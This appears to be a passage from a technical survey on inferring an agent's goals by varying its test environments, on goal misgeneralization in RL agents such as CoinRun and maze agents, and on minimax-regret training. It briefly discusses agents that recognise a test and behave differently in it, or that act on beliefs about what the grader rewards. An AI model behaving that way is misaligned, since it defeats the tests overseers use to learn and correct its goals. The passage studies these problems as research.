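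A cruder version of this search works in the flat. Suppose the robot is optimal, and scale its reward so that the hall is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. If each attempt to get from the hall into the kitchen succeeds with probability q, the robot leaves the study only if it values the study at no more than 4q/(1 + 4q). This limit was ¾ in training. The tester makes the door stick until q is ¼, which lowers the limit to ½. If the robot now stays in the study, it values the study at between ½ and ¾. Setting q to 5/12 then puts the limit at ⅝, halfway between the two, and the tester can keep narrowing the range in this way.

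These tests still can't show whether the study is worth −1 or −100 to the robot, because a robot that dislikes the study will leave it however badly the door sticks.

### Choosing from a limited menu

Amin and Singh considered it unrealistic to assume that a tester can set the dynamics at will, so they also studied the case where the tester must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method maintains the set of rewards consistent with all observations so far. For each environment on the list, it computes the minimum amount of this set that the agent's behaviour would rule out. The tester observes the agent in the environment with the largest minimum, updates the set and repeats.

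Greedy choices can be short-sighted, but this does limited harm here because a given observation never rules out more rewards late in the process than it would have earlier. Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume of rewards in n experiments. The greedy method comes within ε of that volume in n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the volume at the start. If V/ε is 100, it needs at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy.

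The method was tested on an agent in a ten-by-ten grid, where the tester could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's largest error averaged 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no new information. Exact greedy choices required too much computation, so each round compared only ten candidate mazes, using a sample of 1,000 reward functions that still fitted the evidence.

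### Two environments can be enough

A soft-optimal agent reveals more in each test. In a single environment, its policy leaves one number per state free, namely the value v(s). Cao and colleagues show that a second environment usually removes this freedom. The agent's reward is the same in both, so their formula for the reward has to give the same answer twice:

λ log π₁(a | s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a | s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

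The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two environments. Each state-action pair gives one equation. With n states, the unknowns are the 2n values of v₁ and v₂.

The two environments are *value-distinguishing* if, whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. In other words, the only change to the reward that stays invisible in both environments is adding a constant. The theorem of Cao and colleagues then states that either no reward fits both policies, or the policies determine the reward up to a constant. A tester should take the first possibility seriously. If she finds that no reward fits, then at least one of her assumptions about the agent is wrong.

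The environments may differ only in the discount factor. In a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one policy and reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the reward was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the original policy for 0.95, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points they tried. Varying the discount factor is less useful for a trained agent, because a tester can seldom change how far ahead the agent looks and will usually have to change the dynamics instead.

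The definition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave an equivalent test on a matrix in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ are placed side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. The results for all the actions are then stacked into one matrix, which has 2n columns for n states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is one less than the number of columns because of the constant. In 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as the condition requires. The two wirings of the buttons fail the condition, which is why the swap could not separate "values L" from "avoids R".

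In some environments, the tester cannot tell candidate goals apart, however many variants they try. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If the robot liked sunshine, for example, its behaviour would never show it, because nothing it does affects the weather. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment, where productivity varies in this way, the matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 required.

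Such a gap may not matter to someone who only wants predictions. The robot's liking for sunshine, for example, would affect its behaviour only if it could control the blinds. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when two environments are enough to predict soft-optimal behaviour in a third. It holds if watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. On a grid with wind, they could never identify the reward, but observations under four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern. The investment model also met this condition for a third environment with much larger productivity shocks.

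### Tests that are too similar

A rank condition is either true or false, but real measurements contain errors. If each button leads to the wrong room with probability e during the test, the second equation becomes x + (1 − 2e)y = m, and the solution is

y = (0.9 − m) / 2e

With perfect data, the tester could find y using any e above zero. With 1,000 episodes in each environment, each measured log-odds has a standard error of about 0.07. After a full swap, where e is 1, the standard error of y is about 0.05, so she can easily tell 0 from 0.9. If e is 0.01, the standard error is about 5, which is too large to tell them apart. She would need 10,000 times as many episodes to match the accuracy of the full swap.

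Cao and colleagues warn of this problem in a remark, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how severe it can be with the example of an agent that has two states and earns reward in one of them. In the first environment its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the second they have a very slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight the effect is. Yet the opposite of the agent's true reward fits its behaviour almost perfectly in both environments, because an agent that can hardly influence anything behaves much the same whatever its reward is. Using this reversed reward in a third environment, where actions matter, would give very poor results.

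They replace the yes-or-no condition with the second principal angle between the two environments, θ₂. If the inferred reward makes the agent's behaviour in both environments optimal to within ε̂, then a policy computed from that reward falls short of the best policy in any other environment by at most

ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

where η and σ are the same constants as in their bound for a single environment. Halving a small angle makes this bound four times as large. Small angles made prediction from a single environment safer, but a tester who is choosing two environments to learn from wants the angle to be large.

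Like the single-environment bound, this one is too pessimistic to estimate the actual error, but the angle is still a good guide to which test to run. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from two agents on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle between the environments, brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, and made it work better under a south wind and on a windless grid with the controls rearranged.

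### Choosing the next test from the results so far

How much a test reveals also depends on the agent's goal, which the tester doesn't yet know. An agent that presses a with probability p gives information about its log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent is evenly split. If the log-odds are 5, the agent presses a more than 99 per cent of the time and each episode gives almost 40 times less information. The best tests therefore offer options that the agent finds about equally attractive and that differ in whatever the tester is still unsure about.

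In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an algorithm for choosing among a finite set of environments. They assume that the agent is soft-optimal with a known degree of randomness and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm first tests the agent in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. From then on, it uses the current estimate to calculate how much changing each combination of weights would change the agent's behaviour in each environment. It picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations that earlier tests revealed least about.

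In the two-button environment, training leaves x − y completely unknown. The swap measures x − y directly. The algorithm would therefore favour the swap over a wiring in which each button leads to either room with equal probability, because that wiring measures only x.

After n rounds with m episodes each, the inferred reward leads to a shortfall in the worst environment on the list of order

d* × d_U / (n × m)

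up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the listed environments can reveal, and d* is a similar number that also allows for noise in the episodes. The guarantee requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the tester kept running the environments in turn, the length of the list would replace d_U in the bound, because she would go on repeating tests that had nothing left to reveal. For environments outside the list, there is an additional error from any combination of weights that no listed environment reveals, and more data does not reduce it.

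Villin and colleagues compared several methods on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method collected 100 episodes from a list of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. One was an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which looks for environments where the current estimate is likely to do worst. The table gives the largest shortfall, multiplied by 100.

| Method of choosing environments | List with uniformly large differences | List with uneven differences |
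|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the benefit in the left-hand column comes from using more than one environment. Careful selection matters when some environments nearly duplicate each other and others are unusual. The version without a warm-up did best in both columns, although the guarantee doesn't cover it.

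The difference was larger with 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 episodes as running the mazes in turn did after 100 episodes. It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal but left the agent room to move, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach. A tester who used only solvable mazes would miss this evidence.

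The test environment can also include other agents. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who announces a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger patrol and a poacher. The follower's response depends only on its reward averaged over the leader's possible actions. The researchers prove that in some games, a leader who always uses the same strategy can't learn enough to choose a good one, however long she watches. If she varies her strategy to draw out informative responses, her shortfall after K rounds is of order 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

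New dynamics can also lead an agent into states it has never visited, where the tester has no evidence about its reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by pooling data from several agents with different rewards in the same environment. No single agent has to visit every state, as long as the others visit the states it misses. This works only if the agents' rewards are all combinations of a few shared components. A tester would need a reason to believe that of separately trained agents, though it may be a fair assumption for a streaming service's customers.

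### What a tester may lack

**The same reward in every test.** The two equations share x and y only if the agent's reward stays the same when the wiring changes. An agent would break this assumption if it recognized a test and behaved differently in it, or if its reward for pressing a button depended on where the button led. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 for pressing a when a leads to L, −0.9 when a leads to R, and no other reward. Under both wirings, it behaves exactly like an agent that values L. But if both buttons led to L, it would press a with probability 0.711, while an agent that values L would have no preference.

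The theorems above exclude such rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, two environments are far too few. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × n × k numbers, and each environment supplies at most n × (k − 1). Even if the tester ignores shaping, she would need more environments than there are states.

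**Known dynamics.** The tester must know the transition probabilities in both environments. Suppose she believes that she has swapped the wires completely, but each button still leads to its old room one time in ten. An agent that values only L will then press a with probability 0.327, and she will calculate that x is 0.09 and wrongly conclude that the agent slightly likes the button. Such errors can also make the rank condition appear to hold when it fails. Rolland and colleagues therefore advise checking the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the condition is to failing. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the condition holds when this value exceeds ε × √(2k) × the larger discount factor.

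The agent must also be competent in the new environment, which means knowing the new dynamics and acting on them. If it has not noticed the swap, it will keep its old policy, and the tester will conclude that it likes the button. An agent that values L but thinks there is an even chance that the wires are swapped will press each button half the time. An agent with x = y = 0.45 would do the same, and so would a confused agent. The two equations have a solution in all of these cases, so solving them does not reveal the mistake.

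A third test could make each button equally likely to lead to either room. An agent with the mixed goal x = y = 0.45 would then press a with probability 0.611, while an agent that valued only L would press it half the time, as would a confused agent. If the tester saw the agent press a about half the time over many trials, she could reject the mixed goal, but she would still need other evidence to tell a competent agent that valued only L from a confused one.

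Unfamiliar surroundings may also make the agent act more randomly. If this halved its log-odds after the swap, an agent that values only L would press a with probability 0.389, and the tester would wrongly attribute a quarter of its preference to the button. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and separately Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to imperfect agents by adding an error that depends on how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour for its own reward. The tester can't measure that shortfall directly because she doesn't know the reward.

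**The agent's goal must stay the same between tests.** Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, as economists often do. This works if the expert adapts its behaviour but keeps the same reward. Further training could make a neural network competent in the new environment, but it could also give the network a new goal, and the equations from the two environments would then describe different agents. Someone testing software can prevent this by freezing the weights and starting each test with an identical copy, which someone studying people or mice can't do. If the agent has a memory, the tester can let each copy explore the new environment first and count only the episodes after its behaviour has settled.

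## What happened when agents were trained on ambiguous environments

If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, an agent might learn either one, or neither. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested this on neural networks that played simple video games. They rewarded each agent for one thing, designed the training levels so that a simpler behaviour earned about the same reward, and then changed the levels to see what the agent would do. The agents received only the pixels on the screen as input and normally trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many to solve by memorizing moves.

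### Coins, cheese, keys and gems

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the level. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same behaviour in every training level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

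An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often in *CoinRun*, using 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.1 per cent. The researchers thought the agent's small advantage might come from avoiding hazards.

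Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

Agents sometimes learned goals that did not fit the training reward perfectly. In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, which made the corner an imperfect guide to where the cheese was. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer who listed only the goals that earn a perfect training score would have left out the goal of reaching the corner.

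In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent whose only goal was to collect keys would have had no reason to open chests and could have failed training. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description predicts the behaviour but does not specify a reward function.

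In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem), so it seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this preference to the way images encode colour. A network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only one of those two channels. An agent that uses only the red channel will detect a yellow gem but may miss a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in a simplified maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and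 the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. They also found that the original test was uneven, because shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

All 100 agents had the same training reward and the same kinds of level, so nobody could have predicted an individual agent's preference from those alone. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. In 2026, Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did in mazes with different images and objects. The 89 per cent figure therefore describes one set of networks and images, and does not show that agents in general learn colour before shape.

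### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else, or it may simply be lost. To separate these cases, Langosco and colleagues adopted a distinction that Orseau and colleagues had drawn in 2018. An *agent* chooses actions in order to earn some reward R, while a *device* follows a fixed rule d. For an observed trajectory τ, they compute the probability of seeing it under each explanation:

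p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible rules

By the paper's definition, a policy shows *goal misgeneralization* if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its trajectories there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible behavioural objective R is then proportional to p(τ | R) × prior(R).

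They checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths generated by rule rather than by trained networks. Each candidate reward gave a value of 1 for being in one particular square. The devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them, such as a wall or an empty space.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
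| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The definition correctly classifies the walker that heads for the old position as goal-directed and the one that wanders as lost.

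The calculation is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the same ambiguities apply. A shaped reward, for example, makes every trajectory exactly as likely as the original reward does, so if both were on the list, the evidence would not change their relative probabilities from the prior. This problem did not arise in the grid because the list contained only one simple reward per square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments. They did not compute the sums for CoinRun or the mazes, where they judged by eye that the agents were acting competently.

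### The wall that the agent walked through

If an agent runs to the end of a CoinRun level, its goal could be to move right or to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall might have gone through by accident, but it would then have turned back.

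The training algorithm trains two networks that share their early layers. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had gone through, so an actor that sought the highest estimate would have stayed at the wall.

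Neither network had learned to value the coin. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no significant difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of a different CoinRun agent did not represent the coin. "Get the coin" may therefore fit the training record perfectly without being a goal that such a network can pursue.

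The trained system's actions therefore suggested that it wanted to go right, while its value estimates suggested that it wanted to be at the wall. The theorems about inverse reinforcement learning do not cover this case, because they assume that a single reward explains both what the agent does and how much it values each state. Under that assumption, value estimates would be extra evidence about the same reward.

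An observer could still force the two readings into one answer. The formula of Cao and colleagues accepts any policy that gives every action some probability, together with any value function, and returns a reward that fits both. Suppose the critic gives 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it, and the actor goes through with probability 0.98 and waits with probability 0.02. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.999, the formula gives

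going through: log 0.98 + 9 − 0.999 × 6 ≈ 2.99

waiting: log 0.02 + 9 − 0.999 × 9 ≈ −3.90

These numbers imply that the agent strongly wants to walk through walls and strongly wants to avoid standing beside them. The inferred reward is mathematically correct, but the agent never encountered a permeable wall in training, and a much simpler explanation is that its actor and critic networks generalized differently. A tester with access to a critic should check whether it agrees with the actor before using both to infer one goal.

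A single policy can also be hard to describe with one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. A statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing that it would was 71.4 per cent accurate.

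One of these distances was the straight line from the mouse to the cheese, which mattered even after the model controlled for the number of steps. If the agent were weighing a reward for cheese against a reward for the corner, only the steps should matter, because it has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese. By changing one of 32,768 internal values, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. The network therefore represented the cheese as a goal, even though the mouse often went elsewhere.

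### Testing an agent and retraining it

The permeable wall and the randomly placed coins both put an agent in a situation that separates two goals. The wall tested a trained agent without changing its weights, whereas the random coins were part of training and produced a different agent. The good results with 2 per cent random coins are therefore not new evidence about the original agent's goal.

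In the two-button environment, an agent might like pressing button a (x = 0.9) and place no value on the rooms (y = 0). Swapping the wires in a test reveals these two numbers without changing them.

Now suppose a developer *trains* the agent with the wires swapped, giving a reward of 1 for leaving L. Pressing a now leads to the wrong room, so training lowers x and raises y. If x and y are the agent's only parameters and the learning rate is 1, one exact gradient update changes x to about 0.715 and y to about 0.185. The log-odds of pressing a fall from 0.9 to 0.53. If she measured them then, she would learn about the updated agent, not the original one.

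The effect of the swapped episodes also depends on how common they are. If they make up half of training, the agent stops favouring button a under the swapped wiring after five updates. If they make up 1 per cent, this takes more than 200 updates. During that time, the ordinary episodes reward the agent for pressing a, so its preference for a keeps growing at first.

Brown and Young model real networks in a similar way. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, then retrained most of them on a second object. Afterwards they offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in its training, and recorded which object it reached first.

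The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the bigger the difference between two objects' scores, the more likely the agent was to choose the higher-scoring one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. This is good evidence that a reward-like description can predict what an agent does outside training, even though training did not require its preferences to be consistent there.

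Agents continued to value features of the first object after they were retrained on a second object, even when it lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. To predict these effects, Brown and Young represented an agent of 4.8 million parameters by ten numbers and simulated how training would change those numbers. A version of this model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, they trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed alone can change a preference.

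A developer who finds an unwanted goal and trains against it should therefore retest the agent on levels she did not use for retraining.

### How common a distinguishing level has to be

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how much training on such levels is enough. They call a level *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score for the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner usually qualifies, because a mouse that wants only to visit the corner could go there and stay without eating the cheese. The definition requires only one such policy because another mouse with the same goal might happen to eat the cheese on its way.

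Their theorem for ordinary training shows that an agent can fail every distinguishing level and still pass if such levels are rare enough. In the flat, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, a robot that values the study at ½ would fail only if the kitchen door stuck in at least about 2.6 per cent of training episodes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. In Cheese in the Corner and their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

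The length of training matters too. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents on a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. Even when they placed the cheese at random in 60 per cent of episodes, a typical agent headed for the corner for a long period of training. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it took a route to the corner that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. A developer who stopped training early would have had a corner-seeking agent, despite the many levels that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

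Their explanation is that learning trades a policy's score against its simplicity. For an idealized learner that updates probabilities over policies, they show that a simpler but worse policy can be preferred until the number of episodes n reaches roughly

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

*Regret* is how far a policy's average score falls short of the best possible. If two policies differ only in how they behave on distinguishing levels, making those levels half as common halves the difference in regret, so n / log n has to double before the learner switches from one policy to the other. Elliott and colleagues have not proved that neural networks follow this rule, but in their experiments an estimate of complexity rose with each new stage, averaging about 28, 126 and 329 over 25 agents.

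### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Ordinary training gives each level a weight equal to its frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose giving more weight to the levels where the agent's regret is high. In the ideal version, an adversary sees the agent's policy π and chooses the distribution of levels Λ that makes its regret G as large as possible. Training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

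minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

This is called *minimax regret*. A robot that stays in the study when the door sticks has a regret of 1.07 in those episodes. The adversary can make the door stick in every episode, so it no longer matters how rare sticking doors were originally.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever mixture of the levels it meets there. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in every level and have no regret. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε, whatever levels the adversary chooses. Its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything about its level.

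Real training can only approximate the adversary. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly, and a more advanced method also makes small edits to them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents with the right goal when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. When the editing method could calculate the best possible score exactly, it was robust in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

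A developer usually can't calculate the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest score the agent had achieved so far. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate probably made the distinguishing levels look less important than they were.

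The method also relies on a correct reward in the unusual levels. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without one in CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward, and a proprietary algorithm proposed two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4 per cent of test levels. Deciding between the candidates took new information from a person. When someone looked at two pictures and chose the right candidate, the figure rose to 71.7 per cent.

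Minimax regret guarantees a good score but does not identify the learner's objective. An agent could have any goal that leads to near-optimal behaviour in every level the adversary can choose, and act differently in other levels. Adding more levels narrows the set of possible goals but may not rule out reward-seeking, because an agent that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards could do well in every level that has a grader.

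## Allowing for unknown planning, unknown beliefs, or no goal

In every calculation so far, the tester assumed a behavioural model in which the agent was optimal or soft-optimal, knew what its actions did, and had a reward to pursue. Any of these assumptions may be wrong for a real agent, and the same behaviour can then support a very different conclusion about the reward.

### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a way of planning

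Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between a reward and behaviour a *planner*. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to split it into a planner and a reward, and many splits fit. Here are three for an agent in the two-button environment that always ends up in room L:

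| Planner | Reward | Choice when a leads to L | Choice when b leads to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the plan with the highest total | 1 for leaving L | a | b |
| Picks the plan with the lowest total | −1 for leaving L | a | b |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed habit | Anything | a | b |

No test of behaviour, including swapping the wires, can separate these agents. The maximizer and the minimizer act the same way in every environment. Swapping the wires would rule out a simple habit of always pressing *a*, but the observer can instead propose a habit with a separate rule for each wiring. New environments can therefore remove experimental unidentifiability but not this kind of ambiguity.

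Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns the same policy for every reward will do. In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how likely a policy π is under a reward R has to average over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without some view of which planners are likely, the left-hand side has no value and the behaviour gives no evidence about the reward.

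Preferring the simplest explanation of a policy does not reliably identify the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. A short extra program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, by running the planner on the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the fixed habit with a reward of 0. The degenerate pair's description is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its negative. How much length these steps add depends on the programming language. Someone could rig a language to favour the right answer, but in ordinary languages these operations are short.

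Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is a good deal longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the strength of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The conjecture may not hold for a trained agent. If a network contains a search procedure and an objective, the shortest description of its policy may be "run this search on this objective". The program for the "habit" would then contain the planner and the reward. An observer could not use its length to choose between the descriptions, but someone who could read the program would see the search.

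How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Engineers can describe the same controller as maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost, and they predict the same movements either way. The difference matters when someone uses the reward without the planner it was paired with. If an algorithm returned "−1 for leaving L" and a developer trained a new agent to maximize it, the new agent would go to R. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about a case like this, in which a machine has to serve people's preferences without copying their mistakes.

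A tester who only wants predictions can still get them wrong if the planner changes. Suppose a short-sighted agent gets 0.9 for pressing a and 5 for leaving R, but considers only the immediate reward. It presses a under every wiring, just like a far-sighted agent that is rewarded only for pressing a. If an upgrade let the short-sighted agent look two steps ahead, it would value b at 4.5 under the original wiring and switch to pressing b.

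### Whether knowing the training algorithm helps

Unlike someone studying human behaviour, a developer knows how she trained the agent and can inspect every weight. In some systems she also wrote the planner, as in a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. The planner and the objective are then separate by design.

A researcher might also learn the planner from examples. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the approach ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward could be enough to infer the rest from data. They call these "normative assumptions" because no observation can supply them.

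For a network that turns inputs directly into actions, however, the training algorithm is not the planner. The algorithm turns the *training reward* into a policy, while the planner turns the *learner's objective* into a policy. A developer could train a hundred agents on different rewards and learn to predict well what kind of agent each reward produces. That would be valuable, but it would give her no examples of an objective paired with the policy it produces, because she would not know what objective any of the agents had acquired.

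The training score can't distinguish the maximizer, the minimizer and the agent acting from habit either, since all three would have earned the same score. The training algorithm's inductive biases could still favour one of them, but nobody can yet reliably predict an agent's objective from those biases, let alone its planner. For most networks, the algorithm is therefore better evidence about which policies are likely than about how to split a policy into a planner and an objective.

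### Which mistakes in the model do little harm

In practice an observer picks a behavioural model and hopes that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate worked out how close it has to be. Suppose the agent turns its reward R into behaviour by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data she will settle on some reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R)

The mistake is harmless if R̂ always agrees with R about whatever she wants to know. She might want to know only which policies are best, or how all the policies rank.

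| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, since the ranking can be wrong even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong value of λ |

Of these models, the Boltzmann-rational one leads to the least serious errors when it is wrong. Suppose an agent takes its best action 95 per cent of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality with β = 1 will correctly infer that pressing a is better than pressing b, but she will wrongly put the difference in value at 2.94, whether the reward for leaving L is 1 or 100.

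Confusing two standard models can do more damage. Suppose the agent is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and its only reward is 1 for leaving L, but room R has ten identical exits. The bonus for randomness makes R worth log 10, or about 2.3, while L is worth 1, so the agent presses b about 76 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will conclude that the agent prefers what it finds in R, even though its reward there is 0.

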